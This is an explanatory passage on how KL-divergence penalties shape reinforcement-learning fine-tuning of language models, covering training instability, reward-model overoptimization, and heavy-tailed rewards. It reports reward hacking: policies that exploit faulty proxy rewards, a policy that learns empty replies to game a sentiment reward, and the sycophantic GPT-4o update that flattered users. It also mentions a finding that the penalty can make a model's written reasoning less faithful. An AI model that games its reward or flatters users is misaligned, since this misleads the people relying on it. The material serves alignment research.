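The clearest evidence that a penalty on divergence from the reference model can be essential comes from *Ring-Zero* (2026). It applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero, and scaled the approach to a trillion parameters. In runs without the penalty, the policy's entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed, while in runs with it, entropy stayed at a healthy level and the reward rose steadily.

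Other runs have done well without a KL penalty. The OLMo-2-7B run with β = 0 stayed healthy for about a million responses, and Lambert notes that the developers of GLM-5 and the Kimi models have dropped the penalty too.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained with GRPO to write and refine programs for graphics processors over several turns. During training, the model began to produce nonsensical and repetitive text, which its developers attributed to instability. They tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the reward stopped rising. A strict limit on the gradient norm worked better. This suggests that some garbled text results from oversized updates rather than from being rewarded, and that limiting the updates can be enough to prevent it in such cases.

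Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, met a similar trade-off when they trained agents to complete command-line tasks. Their main model, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, could make up to 64 tool calls per task. Its success rate on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 16.1% to 28.8%, although many runs collapsed after about 300 of the planned 500 steps. The team evaluated the model every 100 steps and kept the best version, so a late collapse did not have to ruin the result.

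A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the overall reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0). Ivison and colleagues mention this comparison only in passing, which makes it weaker evidence than a full set of runs with different values of β. They also found that increasing the group size from 8 to 32 responses per prompt helped. Pilot runs with fewer than five turns showed no instability, but instability grew once tasks took more than ten turns.

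### Two copies of one model

Much of the instability in these agent runs comes from a mismatch between two copies of the policy, which a reference model does not directly address. Developers usually generate responses with one copy, the sampler, which runs on software built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another copy in separate training software. Even with identical parameters, the two programs do the arithmetic differently and produce slightly different probabilities.

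Rounding is one source of the difference. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many developers use, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Rounding a logit to the nearest value can therefore shift it by up to 0.0625, which changes the token's odds by about 6%. Ivison and colleagues greatly reduced the largest mismatches in the Qwen 3.5 model by computing its final layer in 32-bit precision. An older Qwen model had no such large mismatches even without this change.

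Delay can also make the sampler differ from the copy being trained. The sampler often continues with old parameters while the other copy trains, which keeps all processors busy. In the TMax runs, the sampler could be up to four steps behind. In mixture-of-experts models, the two copies may also send the same token to different sub-networks.

The mismatch matters because policy-gradient methods assume that the responses came from the model they are updating. Small errors also add up over a long task. If the sampler diverges from the training copy by 0.0001 nats per token, the total is a negligible 0.1 nats over a 1,000-token answer, but 3 nats over 30,000 tokens. At 3 nats, a typical response is about 20 times as likely under the sampler as under the training copy. This fits the pattern that Ivison and colleagues saw with longer tasks.

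Tool use adds a different difficulty, because a command's output can show the agent text that neither the trained model nor the reference model would have written. Microsoft (2026) reports that the reference model often assigns much lower probability in such contexts, and that training can become more erratic there while the average KL divergence, entropy and reward look normal.

In the *Ring-Zero* comparison, the difference between the two copies' log-probabilities grew without limit when there was no KL penalty and stayed under control when there was one. Penalising drift from the starting model can therefore limit the mismatch indirectly. The project also tested IcePop, which ignores tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. The run lasted longer with IcePop but still failed at around step 2,700, too late for a 500-step test to detect.

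### Limiting drift from the sampler

If disagreement with the sampler causes the instability, developers can limit that disagreement directly. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple example with small models trained from scratch, which had no reference model. Its GRPO runs used a KL penalty towards the policy that had generated the samples, with β = 0.04. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when reward came only at the end of a sequence, with errors increasing during training. A KL penalty can thus stabilise training without tying the policy to its starting point.

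PPO's clipping compares the policy with the one that produced the samples, but it uses only the probability ratio of the sampled token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which measures how far the whole next-token distribution has moved. Comparing every token in the vocabulary is computationally demanding, so DPPO uses approximations. The TMax recipe uses one that treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else, so the divergence is the change in the sampled token's probability.

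The table compares the two rules for updates that would move a token's probability further from the sampler's.

| | Rare token | Common token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under the sampler | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| Probability under the training copy | 0.0003 | 0.75 |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| PPO, ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | Blocks the update | Allows it |
| Change in probability | 0.0002 | 0.15 |
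| DPPO, change of at most 0.1 | Allows the update | Blocks it |

PPO's ratio rule blocks a negligible change to a rare token but allows a large change to a common one. Numerical noise affects the ratios of rare tokens most, so the ratio rule is especially unreliable when the two copies disagree. Both rules allow any update that brings the token's probability back towards the sampler's.

In the TMax experiments, the collapse was less severe with DPPO than with GRPO, but it still occurred. Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, sees a wider shift in agent training from penalising drift from the reference model towards limiting drift from the sampler.

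A KL penalty against a fixed reference model and a limit on drift from the sampler are not interchangeable for keeping text coherent. The sampler moves along with the policy, as PPO's trust region does, so limiting drift from it can stop a sudden collapse into gibberish but not a slow change of style.

Researchers have already refined DPPO. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO uses the divergence to decide whether the policy has moved too far, but still relies on the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update would move it further. These can disagree. Suppose that there are only three possible tokens:

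| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampler | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Training copy before the update | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Training copy after the update | 0.540 | 0.098 | 0.362 |

The sampled token, A, belongs to a good response, and its probability is already slightly above the sampler's. Raising it further still reduces the KL divergence from the sampler to the training copy, from 0.182 to 0.178 nats, because the update takes most of the added probability from C, which was much further above the sampler's value. DPPO would block this update if the divergence were over its limit, because it uses A's probability ratio to decide whether an update increases the divergence. The newer method uses the divergence itself.

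*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats PPO, DAPO and DPPO as one family of methods that differ in which divergence they limit and how they estimate it. In its experiments, results depended heavily on both choices. Comparing a run with a KL penalty to a run without one may therefore give different results depending on which of these limits both runs use.

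## What a small KL divergence does not guarantee

A training run can be stable and stay close to its reference model but still make the policy's responses worse. KL divergence adds up changes in token probabilities, and each token's contribution depends on how unlikely it is under the reference model, not on how much it matters to the reader.

### Decisive words and harmless style

Suppose a user asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with a blood thinner. The reference model begins its answer with "No" 98% of the time and with "Yes" 2% of the time. Another policy always begins with "Yes" and then continues exactly as the reference model would after that word. This policy has reversed the advice, and its KL divergence from the reference model is −ln 0.02, or 3.9 nats. The entire divergence comes from the first token, even if 500 more tokens follow. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.2.

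Now suppose another policy merely prefers plain words, such as "use" instead of "utilise". A long answer contains 100 such choices. The reference model takes the plain word 60% of the time, and the policy takes it 90% of the time. Each choice adds 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23 nats. The total is about 23 nats, so this harmless change produces almost six times as much KL divergence as the dangerous one.

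Differences between real models are often much larger. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with their base versions and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. That adds up to about 830 nats on a page of 3,000 bytes, so a reversed piece of advice that contributes 3.9 nats would not be noticeable in the total.

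Reward-driven training also seems to have much of its effect through a few tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained on verifiable rewards. The GRPO version gave nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original at over 98% of positions in the responses, and the DAPO version, which had no KL penalty, did so at over 83%.

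The team then generated responses with one model, but took the next token from the other wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. The table shows how many tokens per response they had to replace to transfer or erase the gains on AIME 2024.

| Main writer | Source of replacements | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | GRPO version | 38 | 8.2% | Over 25% |
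| GRPO version | Untrained | 29 | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Untrained | DAPO version | 280 | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO version | Untrained | 173 | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

At most 10% of the tokens in a response were changed, and the untrained model's replacements mostly looked reasonable to a reader. The experiment measured correctness, and it counted changed tokens instead of measuring divergence in nats, but it confirms that a few plausible-looking choices can determine whether a long response succeeds.

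### True reward and measured reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known measurements of how drift affects quality. A learned reward model only approximates what people want, but asking people to judge every stage of many training runs would cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they trained policies against the proxies with PPO and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

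The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

gold score = d × ( a − b × ln d )

where a and b depend on the proxy. The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, chosen for illustration, it gives:

| KL divergence | 1 nat | 4 nats | 16 nats | 50 nats | 122 nats |
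| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold score | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0 |

At 122 nats, the policy is no better than before training. The formula puts this point at e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at the peak, whatever the values of a and b.

The KL at which the gold score peaks depends on the proxy. With larger proxies, the policy could drift further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

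The KL divergence needed for a given gain in reward depends on the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. PPO needed far more KL for similar gains. They therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised, and they note that a small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

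### The penalty and stopping early

Those runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied β and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so it affected true quality the way stopping an unpenalised run early would. At a given KL, penalised policies earned a higher proxy score, but this only widened the gap between measured and true reward. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

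If the result holds, a developer could omit the penalty and stop training at the right moment. Finding that moment requires a trusted score, such as fresh human judgements, because the proxy's score doesn't show when the gold score peaks. Choosing a good β requires the same information. The equivalence also concerns only the gold score. Nobody compared how readable the penalised and unpenalised policies were at equal KL, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty protects coherence better than early stopping.

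Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall, including in direct alignment methods, which learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula relates these methods' KL divergence to their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that they peak after 30% to 40% of the training data and then get worse as KL grows. It also compares the effect of the penalty in its own method to early stopping.

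In theory, periodically resetting the reference model gives the same optimum in the nth period as keeping the original reference model and dividing β by n. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this by keeping the original reference model and lowering β on a matching schedule. The schedule clearly beat a fixed β but did not do as well as the resets. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. The path to a given optimum can therefore matter, and a KL penalty may do more than early stopping, which only chooses when to stop.

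### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the safe amount of KL depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that only a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and the policy's KL divergence is at most K, they prove that

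gain in true reward ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The term with K gives the largest possible reward gain for a given KL when rewards follow a bell curve. The other term is new, and it caps the gain however far the policy moves. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the cap is reached at a KL of ln 601, or 6.4 nats. Further drift cannot raise the guaranteed limit and only gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Doubling the number of comparisons moves the point where the cap is reached by only 0.7 nats.

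Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), and this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels. A curve in ln M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. They selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training policies, and trained policies could behave differently.

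A KL budget that is safe with one reward model can be too large with another. A budget also only limits the damage from a faulty reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a policy confined to a small region around the reference model still optimises the faulty reward within that region.

### Rare errors with enormous rewards

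In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues ask whether a tight KL limit guarantees that little can go wrong. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as true value plus an error. The answer then depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns.

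Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. A policy raises this chance to 1% and otherwise copies the reference model. Its average reward rises by about 15, but its KL divergence is only

0.01 × ln( 0.01/10⁻⁹ ) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 = 0.15 nats

If the policy instead puts a probability of 1 in 100,000 on rewards above a million, the gain is still 15, but the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. If rewards followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

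If those extreme rewards are all errors, true value hardly changes, because nearly all of the policy's responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward, however small the KL limit. They do not prove that training would find these policies, and they think reward and KL are more likely to grow together.

There is also a proof that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without bound if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

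Current reward models do not seem to meet the heavy-tail assumption. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama model with Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards looked roughly like a bell curve. They also searched for high-scoring nonsense strings, but using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A pass/fail check cannot produce heavy-tailed rewards. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference model can raise its pass rate by at most 10 percentage points.

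Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. It stayed much steadier with a penalty on Rényi divergence, which is more sensitive to large probability ratios. In the example with a threshold of 1,000, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.15.

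The reassuring theorem's independence assumption probably fails too. Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline, which should not happen with independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that responses with large errors tend to have features people dislike. Errors can be harmful even if they average zero at every level of quality. If only mediocre responses have large errors, the highest-scoring responses will be mediocre, so even very strong selection for the score will produce mediocre responses.

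### Close to an imitator, far from the people

A policy can stay close to the reference model and still be far from the people who wrote the model's training text. Developers trust the model because it learned from human text, but it only approximates those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose that doctors never recommend a certain drug, and a model that imitates them recommends it 1% of the time because it cannot be sure that they never do. A policy that copies the model has a KL divergence of 0 from the model but an infinite divergence from the doctors, even though the doctors' own divergence from the model is just 0.01 nats.

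Their main theorem assumes an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which gives weight to every computable explanation of the data and more weight to shorter programs. One possible explanation is that people behave as observed until some new event occurs and maximise reward from then on. Nothing in the data rules this out, because the event has never happened. If adding this exception makes the program 30 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the original explanation. A policy can then switch to maximising reward after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats, no matter how long it continues.

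More training data helps very little, because it only makes simple new events harder to find. The theorem is worrying if, as Cohen and colleagues argue, policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward are often harmful.

An experiment with the Mixtral language model illustrated part of the argument. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the original model wrote the student's, and the reward measured how positive the student sounded. The policy's design capped its KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation.

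At a KL divergence of 20 nats from the untrained model, the policy learned to give empty replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and empty replies from the teacher made empty replies from the student more likely. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty lines. After those, the untrained model also assigned high probability to further empty lines, much as it does to the continuation of a repeated phrase. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to these 89% of the time.

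A cap of 20 nats on the total KL divergence kept the average below 0.08 nats per token, but the model still produced empty lines. In longer conversations with the same cap, the average was even lower, but the share of empty lines stayed the same or grew. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend watching the total divergence instead of the average per token.

No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, although training does reward accurate prediction. The experiment shows that a real model gives simple, repetitive behaviour enough probability for a policy to exploit. It does not show that the best way to earn reward is generally simple, which the theorem also requires, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to test the full prediction. Unlike the imitator in the theory, real reference models learned from text by all sorts of people, so some harmful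 behaviour may be fairly likely from the start.

One proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it, and asks for help when the explanations disagree. A policy that stays close to this imitator will, with high probability, also stay close to the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

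### Natural sentences and what they are for

One argument in online discussions of AI safety is that the KL penalty works mainly at the level of sentences, stopping a policy from writing gibberish but doing little to restrain the text's purpose. A policy could still write long, elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating on the task.

Others put more trust in methods that limit changes in a policy's behaviour. If training moves probabilities only a little at a time, a policy is unlikely to adopt a strange strategy that has never worked for it, even if that strategy would score well. They concede that limiting how much actions change does not limit how much outcomes change, and people care about the outcomes.

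The arithmetic supports much of the first argument. Like the reversed advice about the painkiller, a bad plan adds to the KL divergence only once. If the reference model would follow the plan in one response out of 1,000, always following it adds 6.9 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.35, which a reward of 1 easily outweighs. Gibberish adds to the divergence with every strange token, so a hundred tokens at 10 nats each add 1,000 nats, and the penalty is 50.

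The penalty can still block a plan that the reference model finds extremely unlikely. If the plan's probability is one in a trillion, the divergence is 27.6 nats, and with β = 0.05 the penalty is 1.4, more than a pass/fail reward could offset. But with β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.03. If Cohen and colleagues are right, simple plans are seldom that unlikely under a good imitator.

Reward-driven training can make a model behave badly while its text stays fluent. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards. The update did well in offline tests, but OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. Lambert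 gives no KL divergence for the run, but the model's prose was clearly still fluent.

In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that the KL penalty used to keep text natural can also make a model's written reasoning a less faithful record of what the model does.
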